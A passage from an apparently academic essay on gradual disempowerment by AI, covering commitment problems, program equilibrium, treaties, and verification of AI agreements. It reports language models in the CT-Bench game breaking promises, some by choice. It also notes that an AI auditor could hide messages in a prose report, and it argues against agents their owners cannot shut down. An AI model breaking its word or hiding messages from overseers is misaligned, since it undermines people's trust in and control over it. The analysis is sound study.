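People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as passive onlookers and for depicting each loss of influence as leading to further losses, with nothing pushing the other way. New technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on AI.

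Jedlička expects resistance to AI to grow, since many of the workers at risk are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise. This resistance could start before AI becomes powerful enough to cause the losses people fear. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. If enough people believed the forecasts of disempowerment, their reaction could prevent the forecasts from coming true.

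This is a useful correction to any account in which people watch their influence disappear and do nothing. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect AI to weaken it. Jedlička fairly replies that they give conflict too little attention. However, the historical examples do not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was meant to remove, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

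The prospect of resistance also doesn't support the claim that self-interest is enough, because a strike or protest movement faces its own collective action problem. Jedlička's argument suggests that people might overcome this problem, as angry people often do, but they would still face it.

Resistance would probably succeed in some countries and fail in others. Jedlička thinks the European Union may cope better with job losses because of its stronger worker protections, and that the Chinese government could control the spread of AI more tightly than the American one. These differences make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely, but they could also leave the more cautious countries exposed. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. If Greenblatt is right that staying in control takes few resources, a country whose citizens win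 strict limits on AI can keep them whatever its rivals do. If it takes many, the country's government will need its rivals to accept limits too, and a way to be sure they will keep their word.

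## Commitment: making a promise to restrain believable

A government that agrees with its rivals to limit AI needs to believe that they will still want to keep the agreement next year. Even if they are all sincere when they sign, a country that gains an advantage over the others while the agreement is in force may then do better by leaving it. Social scientists call this a commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because a party will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. This can happen even when the parties know everything about each other.

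### Deals that fail between well-informed rivals

The political scientist James Fearon used this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why rational governments sometimes fight. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to it. Governments may fail to reach one because they hide how strong or determined they are, but they can also fail when they hide nothing. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

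Fearon distinguishes this from the assurance game. He doubts that two governments would fail to solve a pure assurance game if they could talk to each other.

A shift in power can also make a promise of restraint hard to believe. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise not to use their future strength against Austria, Germany's ally, in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fear of a stronger Russia probably did not cause the war by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk one.

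In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and other conflicts. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the side gaining power cannot compensate the side losing it.

The argument also applies to a company's owners and workers. Suppose they have 100 to divide each year, and both value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. The workers can call an all-out strike. The winner takes all the money from then on, but the strike permanently reduces it to 90 a year. If the workers have a 60% chance of winning, a strike is worth 540 to them and 360 to the owners. Both would do better with a permanent 60–40 split of the original 100, worth 600 to the workers and 400 to the owners.

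Now suppose that AI will be able to do most of the work by next year, which will cut the workers' chance of winning a strike to 30%. The owners will then be able to push the workers' income down to 27 a year, because a strike would be worth no more than that. An income of 27 a year starting next year is worth 243 today. To persuade the workers not to strike now, the owners would have to pay them the missing 297 this year, but only 100 is available. The owners could promise 60 a year for ever, but the workers can see that the owners would gain by breaking that promise as soon as the AI was running, so they strike.

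### When power shifts slowly

The drift is usually slower than that, which changes the result. Suppose the workers' chance of winning a strike falls from 60% to 30% over 15 years, at 2 percentage points a year. Waiting a year now costs the workers much less, so an offer of just over 70 is enough to prevent a strike this year, and about 68 is enough the next. The owners can afford each of these offers, and the workers never do better by refusing one. After 15 years the workers are getting 27 a year, the same as after the sudden change. The higher early offers compensated the first workers for their weakening position, but anyone who joined later gets only the 27.

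In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) obtained a similar result for states that bargain over territory, where land gained this year strengthens an army next year. If small transfers of land cause only small changes in power, the states never fight, and one makes a long series of small concessions instead. The concessions stop at a stable division if each adds little to the other side's strength, but if each adds a lot, a state that starts out weaker loses all or nearly all of its territory.

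These models help explain why people might not revolt against gradual disempowerment even if they saw it coming. They also suggest that sudden changes are more likely to cause open conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, applies Fearon's argument to a state about to build superintelligence, and finds a significant risk that a rival would attack first. The models treat each side as a single decision-maker that knows the odds exactly, but real workers would also have to organise their strike, which makes them even less likely to act in time.

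### Why the powerful cannot bind themselves

According to the political Coase theorem, parties that can bargain without cost should agree on efficient policies whoever holds power, since they can share the gains. Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why this often fails. A court can make a company honour a contract, but no higher authority can make a government honour a promise about how it will use its own power. Suppose a ruler fears that a reform that would make the country richer would also remove him from office, so he blocks it. Citizens could offer to compensate him for stepping aside, but they would have no reason to pay once he had gone. If he offered to stay on and share the gains, nobody could stop him from keeping them.

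A government that automates its offices, police and army could make a similar offer, promising every citizen a generous income for life. But the same automation would take away much of the citizens' power to punish a broken promise, so the income would depend largely on the government's goodwill.

One remedy is to hand over power itself. Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution extended the vote. The elites could have promised to redistribute wealth instead, but they could have broken that promise once the unrest died down, whereas the vote was harder to take back. Fearon likewise points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, because this can save it from attack. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports some laboratory evidence for the general idea. Groups in its experiment reached better outcomes when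 players had more ways to commit themselves, even when using those ways required them to redistribute power.

In the company example, the owners could give the workers a veto over further automation instead of a promise about pay. They would have to do so this year, while the workers can still strike. The veto would also work only if courts kept enforcing it after the workers had lost their other forms of influence.

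### Conditional promises

Rivals of roughly equal strength have another option. In the two firms' prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both proceed, while a firm that proceeds alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If A binds itself to restrain whatever B does, B does best to proceed, and A gets 0. An unconditional promise is therefore useless to A even if B fully believes it.

A conditional commitment is a binding promise to restrain if and only if specified others do the same. Suppose each firm can make such a promise or not, and any firm not bound to restrain proceeds.

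| | B makes the conditional promise | B makes no promise |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the conditional promise | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A makes no promise | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A firm cannot lose by making the promise, and it gains 2 points if its rival makes it too. Proceeding alone is no longer tempting, because the rival won't restrain unless the firm has also made the promise.

Such promises need careful wording. If A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do whatever A does, they keep their word if both hold back, but also if both proceed. Other wordings are impossible to honour. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No two prices can satisfy both advertisements.

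### Programs that check each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to avoid this circularity. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player hand over a computer program that will make the choice. Each program can examine the text of the other one before choosing. In the terms used here, both players could submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, proceed.*

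If both firms submit this program, the texts match, so both restrain and each gets 3. If A submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's program proceeds and A gets at most 1. A therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does B. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It produces cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, without reputation or the threat of outside punishment. The programs avoid an endless loop of predicting each other because they only compare texts.

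The result depends on some demanding conditions:

- Each firm must see the program that the other will really run, and neither must be able to replace it afterwards.
- The program's output must settle what the firm does. If managers can ignore it, an identical copy proves nothing.
- The firms must choose the same program. A stray comma would make both of them proceed. Two programs that always proceed are also in equilibrium, so the firms still need to coordinate.

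Later researchers relaxed the need for exact copies. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result, but occasionally restrains without checking so that the simulations eventually end. Two such programs always restrain. If the chance of restraining without checking is 5%, a rival that always proceeds gets 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Programs that rely on simulation cannot produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of random numbers, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

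People can do something similar without computers. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who each choose a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive toward everyone else. If the lawyers know one another's types, neither spouse can do better than to hire a flexible one. Each lawyer responds to the other's type, so neither has to wait to see what the other does.

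### Too many possible agreements

The commitment folk theorem that Kalai and colleagues prove applies to any two-player game. Suitable conditional commitments can support every outcome that the players could jointly produce and that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. Either player can decline to make a commitment. Kalai and colleagues caution that their commitment devices are mathematical constructs that may not be "natural" in real life.

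The theorem does not guarantee a fair deal, because conditional commitments can make a lopsided deal as stable as a fair one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm can guarantee itself a payoff of 1. The firms could commit to restrain together and get 3 each. They could also commit to toss a coin, with both restraining on heads, and A proceeding while B restrains on tails. A would then get 4 on average and B 1.5, which is still better for B than no agreement.

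Conditional commitments can also harm people outside the agreement. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price has made a conditional commitment. Kalai and colleagues note that when every shop does this, each shop's best choice may be to charge a monopoly price, because none can win customers by cutting prices. AI companies that used conditional commitments to slow down together could use similar ones to keep their prices high.

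### Rushing to commit first

When many agreements are possible, each party has an incentive to commit early to the one it likes best. Suppose joint restraint gives A and B a total of 6 points to divide, and each gets 1 if they fail to agree. A programs its AI negotiator to refuse anything below 4 and shows B the code. B can accept 2 or get 1 by refusing, so it accepts. But B could have anticipated this and programmed its own negotiator sooner. If both do this before seeing the other's code, their demands add up to 8 points, so they fail to agree and each gets 1.

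AI safety researchers call this a commitment race. It resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to throw away their steering wheel forces the other to swerve. The danger is that both will throw theirs away. Parties in such a race have an incentive to bind themselves before they have thought it through. Software could make that easier, because people can usually back down from a rash threat, but a program may leave them no way to do so. Even well-meaning parties could get stuck. If one programmed its AI to punish any demand for more than half, and the other to punish any demand for more than a share based on population, each would see the other as the bully.

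B can weaken A's incentive to rush by sometimes turning down unfair demands. If B accepts the 4–2 split only 60% of the time, A gets 2.8 on average by demanding it, less than the 3 it would get from an equal split. This policy leaves B worse off whenever A makes the demand anyway, and it depends on both agreeing that an equal split is fair. Another proposal is a compulsory delay, during which parties would announce their commitments, see everyone else's, and have a chance to withdraw before any became binding. But parties could still race to make commitments outside the scheme. Researchers still disagree about whether there is a good general solution.

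### Contracts between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game called CT-Bench to test whether AI systems would make good use of binding agreements. Two copies of the same language model move across a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, but one player has no blue chips and the other has no red ones. Each gets 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for every chip left over. They can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break those promises.

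Six models each played 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could reach the corner without help, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only the red player could. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The figure was 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, and tested three types. A trading contract in code listed the squares that each player would pay for, and the game carried it out. A trading contract in ordinary language left another model to decide, move by move, what the players had agreed. Under a points contract, a player who reached the corner gave part of their final score to the other player.

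The coded trading contract worked best, raising the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with this contract, 61% with no contract, and only 46% with the ordinary-language contract. Both kinds of trading contract usually covered too few squares, so the players still had to trade. Players with the ordinary-language version more often assumed their contract was enough.

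On boards where only the red player, the stronger of the two, could finish alone, the coded contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A stronger player that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to sign. The points contract allowed the weaker player to give it points for helping, and some models bargained hard. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the agreed transfers favored it by 7.4 points on average. Companies that lead in AI are in a similar position, so a contract that mainly helps the companies behind them may not attract them.

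CT-Bench is a simple test with only two players, who are copies of the same model and never meet again. The models all date from 2025, and five of the six played each board only once with each type of contract. More importantly, the game itself enforced the coded contracts. Chips changed hands automatically, and a player who could not supply a promised chip scored zero. The experiment is therefore evidence about how models negotiate when somebody else guarantees the result, whereas firms and governments would have to find a guarantor themselves.

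### Commitment devices for AI agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, discuss how AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as buying goods online, could make binding commitments. Agents could use existing devices such as legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done what they agreed. They could also use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically when certain conditions hold. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents running AI companies might one day agree not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others did the same. This would be the kind of conditional commitment needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

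Training an AI agent to keep its word is a weak commitment because the user can shut the agent down. A firm could let its AI negotiator promise restraint, then switch it off the next day and carry on automating. Tennenholtz's result excludes this by assuming that players cannot override the programs they submit.

Building an agent that its owner cannot switch off would be a bad way to solve this problem. A company that gave software irrevocable control over its investment decisions would make its promises more believable, but it would give up the human control that the agreement was supposed to protect. Nobody could correct the agreement if it turned out to be a mistake.

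Putting something valuable beyond the firm's reach is safer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 2 points for proceeding is enough to make both firms restrain. The firms could create this penalty themselves by each leaving a deposit of that size with a third party and losing it if they proceed. Shutting down the agent would not recover the deposit, but people could still leave the agreement if they were willing to lose the money.

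The deposit has to exceed what a firm could gain by cheating, and there may be no deposit large enough for a company that expects to dominate the world economy. The third party also has to be honest and able to tell when a firm has broken the agreement. A smart contract can detect a violation only if it has reliable data about the outside world. It could release a payment when a sum arrived in an account, but it could not detect whether a manager had really reviewed an AI system's decision. Chan and colleagues also warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders, including people who are less able to use these tools.

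### Two treaties

Governments have no court that can reliably seize a deposit, so a treaty has to give its members reasons to stay. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* divides the problem into two stages, in which states first bargain over terms and then enforce them. When states expect to deal with one another for a long time, threats to retaliate make an agreement easier to enforce, but states also have more reason to hold out for favourable terms because they will live with them for longer.

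The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt well with both stages. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling them to those countries. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out nearly all production of CFCs.

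The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries, but had no trade measures against countries that stayed out. The United States signed it but never ratified it. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and it faced no penalty for doing so.

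Trade measures become more powerful as a treaty gains members. Suppose a country gains 2 points by staying outside and proceeding, but loses half a point for each member that stops trading with it. If the treaty has three members, the country loses only 1.5 points, so it stays out. If the treaty has five, it loses 2.5 points and would do better to join. The trade measures thus turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do. The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of joining early by taking effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

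Montreal also addressed an easier problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were developing substitutes. The American government expected large cuts to be worth their cost even if the United States acted alone, mainly because they would prevent skin cancers. Greenhouse gases come from almost every part of the economy, so trade measures would probably have strengthened Kyoto but not made it as successful as Montreal.

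An agreement to limit the overall shift of work to AI would look more like the Kyoto Protocol, since firms and ministries everywhere gain by making that shift. An agreement on only the most advanced systems could look more like the Montreal Protocol, because few companies build them and they depend on specialised chips. Members could refuse to sell chips or computing services to countries that stayed out. But members' own compliance would be harder to check than under a ban on CFCs, because an inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs but has no comparable test for whether a company used a forbidden AI model to design one.

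## Verification: checking restraint without giving away secrets

Firms or governments that deal with one another for years can enforce an agreement without a court by threatening to end their own restraint if another party breaks it. This works only if they find out about the breach in time.

Suppose the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma play it every year, with no fixed end. Each promises to restrain itself until it sees the other proceed, and then to proceed forever. A firm that keeps the promise gets 3 points a year. A firm that breaks it gets 5 a year until its rival notices, and 1 a year from then on.

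Whether the firm gains by cheating depends on how much it cares about later years. Economists measure this with a discount factor, *d*, the value today of a point that arrives next year. If *d* is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 now, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. A firm may have a low *d* because it is impatient, or because it doubts the relationship will last.

If the rival notices after one year, the cheat gains 2 points in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. The losses are at least as large as the gain if *d* is 0.5 or more. If the rival takes *n* years to notice, the cheat gains 2 points in each of those years, and the condition becomes *d*ⁿ ≥ 0.5. Restraint then lasts only if *d* is at least 0.71 when detection takes two years, 0.84 for four years and 0.92 for eight.

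Patient firms can sustain restraint even with unreliable checks. If a breach has the same chance of being detected each year, restraint lasts as long as that chance is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*. The minimum chance is 11% for a firm with a *d* of 0.9 and 67% for one with a *d* of 0.6.

None of this would deter a company that expected two years of secret work to give it an unbeatable lead.

### What lasting commons have in common

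Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without the ruin that Hardin predicted for the herdsmen. In most of these communities, members watched one another closely, and under the best arrangements this took almost no extra effort. In some Spanish irrigation systems, for example, farmers took water in turn. The farmer finishing a turn wanted a little longer, and the next might have liked to start early, but both were at the canal and could see what the other was doing.

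Penalties in these communities usually started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught people taking wood or fodder out of season could demand some cash and saké. Such penalties are much gentler than the firms' threat to abandon restraint for ever, and they work better when mistakes happen. Suppose 100 parties have an agreement that collapses at the first sign of cheating, and each has a 5% chance per year of looking guilty by accident. The agreement has less than a 1% chance of surviving its first year. A small fine for a first offence would let it survive many such errors.

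The communities Ostrom studied had at most about 15,000 members, who could often see the resource and one another. Governments and AI companies do most of their work in private, so they would have to give someone access before anyone could check their restraint.

### When inspection gives too much away

States often refuse inspections even when they aren't cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model one state that might arm in secret and another that wants to check whether it has. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if they reveal too much about the first state's defences, the second may do better to attack than to keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and imperfect inspections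 would be enough.

Iraq shows how much harm the trade-off can cause. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed information useful to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him and whose spies had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

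The trade-off also helps explain which agreements succeed. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortages, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

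The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's compliance through limited inspections. American negotiators had proposed inspections at any time and place, but realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. Under the treaty, a sensor at one missile factory could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

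An AI company has similar reasons to keep inspectors out. An inspector who can confirm what its data centre is doing may also learn how it trains its models or which of its customers are military. The company and its rivals could appoint a neutral inspection agency, but Coe and Vaynman point out that each side may doubt the agency's impartiality or fear that the other will infiltrate it.

### Auditors that forget

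Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. An AI auditor might check company records as the sensor checked missiles. Suppose companies A and B jointly hire one and agree on the questions it will answer, such as whether A trained any model above a certain size this year. The auditor reads all of A's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing and gives both companies a short report. The operator then erases the auditor's copy of the records and all the notes it made while reading them. A human inspector could not read nearly as much and would remember some of what they read.

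Both companies would still have to take some things on trust. B needs to know that the auditor is running the agreed software, that A has not planted text in its records to mislead it, and that the records are complete. Even a perfect auditor could not find a data centre that left no trace in A's files. A needs to know that nobody has kept a copy and that the report contains nothing beyond the agreed answers. The second point is easier to check if the report is a yes or no than if it is a page of prose, in which an auditor could hide a message. Both companies also have to trust whoever built the underlying AI model, which is awkward if the builder is A or B. If every auditor used the same model, a single blind spot could weaken many agreements at once.

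In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof that it has done so. In one example, two countries on the brink of war each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals work out who would win, negotiate a settlement on that basis and forget what they saw. Each country can reveal its secret weapons because the other cannot later use the knowledge in a surprise attack.

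People cannot take such a pill, but AI agents could do something similar inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip uses a hidden key to sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so outsiders can check that the program will delete what it learns. Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which these protections slowed AI chips by no more than 7%.

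The parties then have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring the timing and pattern of memory use. A government with physical access to the chip and a strong reason to read it would be much harder to defend against than an ordinary hacker. The settlement also reveals information. If a government's AI negotiator sets out to demand half of a disputed province and accepts a tenth, the government can infer that the other side's secret weapons are formidable, even though the negotiator remembers nothing about them.

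Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has begun funding work on tools of this kind. Its *Scaling Trust* programme, worth nearly £50 million, aims to let AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify securely on people's behalf. Obadia (2026) sets out the programme's vision of agents that hold people's private information and represent them faithfully. The programme's early projects included one at Cambridge on supply-chain data that outsiders can verify cryptographically. ARIA is also building an "Arena" for testing these tools, which it planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open in early 2027.

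### Checking a limit on the most powerful models

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the largest models, which take thousands of specialised chips to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking what developers say they are doing and looking for what they have not declared. It describes six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Because these sources are largely independent, a cheat would have to defeat every one in use.

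The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against loyal accomplices. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives some of the ratings.

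| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres | Usable now |
| Power use reveals large computing sites | Usable now, but cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Signal delays show roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Counters inside chips record how much computing they do | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |
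| Cryptographic records prove how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Training starts only if several governments approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

The methods that treaties need most are therefore among the least mature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are still hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But this brings back the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since it gives outsiders access to the facility. Technical tools would mainly help by letting inspectors verify compliance while seeing less.

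*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its plan includes special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could analyse sensitive records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Somebody would still have to work out whether the recordings matched what the developer had declared.

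Where other methods can't give enough assurance, inspectors can make sure that the chips are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this in such cases. Checking that chips are off reveals very little about what they were doing before, but while they are off, their owner can't use them even for permitted work.

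An inspection also needs someone willing to request it. AMC Insights (2026) observes that states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected cheat has a powerful ally. It therefore proposes that unusual computing activity trigger these inspections automatically.

### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the weakest point of any agreement based on controlling chips. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

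How much this matters depends on how strict the agreement is. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how easy Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of different sizes are to find, and roughly how long each would take to reach each limit. Sizes are in H100s, a common Nvidia chip. I calculated the times assuming that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

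| Chips at the site | How easy the site is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very hard: fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Hard: has cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable: has unusually large cooling equipment for its size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

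Breaking the looser limit quickly would require a site that satellites would probably find, whereas a shipping container of hardware would be enough to break the stricter one, and the training run could be over before anyone noticed. The looser limit is easier to enforce only because it permits much larger models, and it will have to come down as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

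These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. It could also spread a training run across many small sites, which Scher and Thiergart consider a serious problem. But intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests, and a government that hid a site would have to worry that any technician there might reveal it.

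Counting operations also measures danger only indirectly. Governments could test the models themselves, but according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### What an agreement on the drift would have to check

An agreement to slow gradual disempowerment would have to cover how much judgement people hand over to AI, which satellites can't observe. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why this is much harder to check than a limit on training. Vaynman and Volpe examined how easily outsiders could tell military uses of 24 military technologies from civilian ones, and how widely each technology had spread through the armed forces and the economy.

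Nuclear technology is hard to classify as civilian or military, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But it has few uses, so inspectors who visit an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces or industry. When a technology is both hard to classify and used almost everywhere, inspectors need to see a lot, and everything they see may be sensitive. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where states have almost never agreed on limits, and they expect military AI to end up there.

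Large training runs may be an exception, since they need distinctive equipment in a few places, which makes them more like the nuclear case. Delegating judgement to AI falls well inside the dead zone. It happens in millions of firms, ministries and hospitals, and it can increase without anyone buying a machine or changing a job title. For example, a bank can keep all its loan officers while they gradually stop disagreeing with the software.

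Counting chips would measure this only crudely. A treaty could limit the total computing power available for AI, but the same chips can search for new drugs or decide who receives a disability benefit. If better software doubled each chip's output every year, a fixed number of chips would do eight times as much work after three years. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the everyday use of AI is difficult to monitor, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model.

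An auditor could look at the bank's records instead. A loan officer who approves 200 recommendations in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is too short to really review them. But a bank that knew auditors were checking the time could make its officers wait before clicking. Counting how often officers overrule the software is no better as a test, because they may rightly agree with good software, and a bank could tell them to reject a few applications at random.

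The results of planted mistakes would be harder to fake. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An auditor could slip five flawed recommendations into a loan officer's queue. If an officer who reads carefully catches 80% of such flaws, they would miss all five only about once in 3,000 tests. AI could make these tests cheap enough to run in many organisations, and a confidential auditor could report the results without revealing anything about the bank's customers.

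Even so, the test would show only that officers can spot an error. They might catch every flawed application and still have no say over whom the bank wants to lend to. Influence over that choice is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Checking whether people still have it would mean finding out who really made a decision, which the people involved may not know. A government that relied on AI auditors to find this out across the whole economy would also be handing an important judgement to AI. People would have to recheck a sample of the audits, and somebody would have to make sure that those people were not approving audits without examining them.

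Restraint would be even harder to verify in the armed forces, because an army that let inspectors see how much its commanders relied on AI would also reveal how it planned to fight. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states cannot observe a technology, they may do better to agree on behaviour they can observe. The drawback is that states can then respond only after the damage is done. For gradual disempowerment, this could mean requiring a human judge to hear every criminal appeal in open court, or requiring companies to name a person who is legally responsible for each dismissal. Such rules would protect particular kinds of human authority without measuring how much remains overall. A company could still name somebody who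 approved whatever the software recommended. But a dismissed worker's lawyer could question that person under oath, and someone who had never looked at the case would find it hard to explain the decision.

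## Bargaining: what cheap negotiation can and cannot settle

People have to find terms they all prefer to no deal before they can bind themselves to an agreement or check that others are keeping it. They often fail because negotiating costs too much. If AI agents made negotiating almost free, the people harmed by gradual disempowerment might be able to pay others for restraint, or demand payment for going without it, without waiting for a government to act.

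The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that private deals can settle an externality. Suppose a clinic could save £100,000 a year by replacing its receptionists with AI, but its patients would together lose help and reassurance worth £150,000 a year. If the patients have a right to human staff, the clinic would have to pay them at least £150,000 a year to give it up, which is more than it would save, so it keeps the receptionists. If the clinic has a right to automate, the patients could pay it £120,000 a year not to, and it again keeps the receptionists. The starting right determines who would have to pay, but not whether the receptionists stay. If the patients would lose only £50,000 a year, the clinic would automate whoever held the right.

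Economists call this the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes it as one of the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics. The theorem requires that somebody has a clear initial right, that each side knows what a deal is worth to the other, and that bargaining costs nothing. The last condition rarely holds. If the clinic has the right to automate, a deal to keep the receptionists is worth £50,000 more than it costs, but several thousand patients could easily spend that much finding one another, agreeing who pays what and hiring a lawyer.

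### Agents that bargain for everyone

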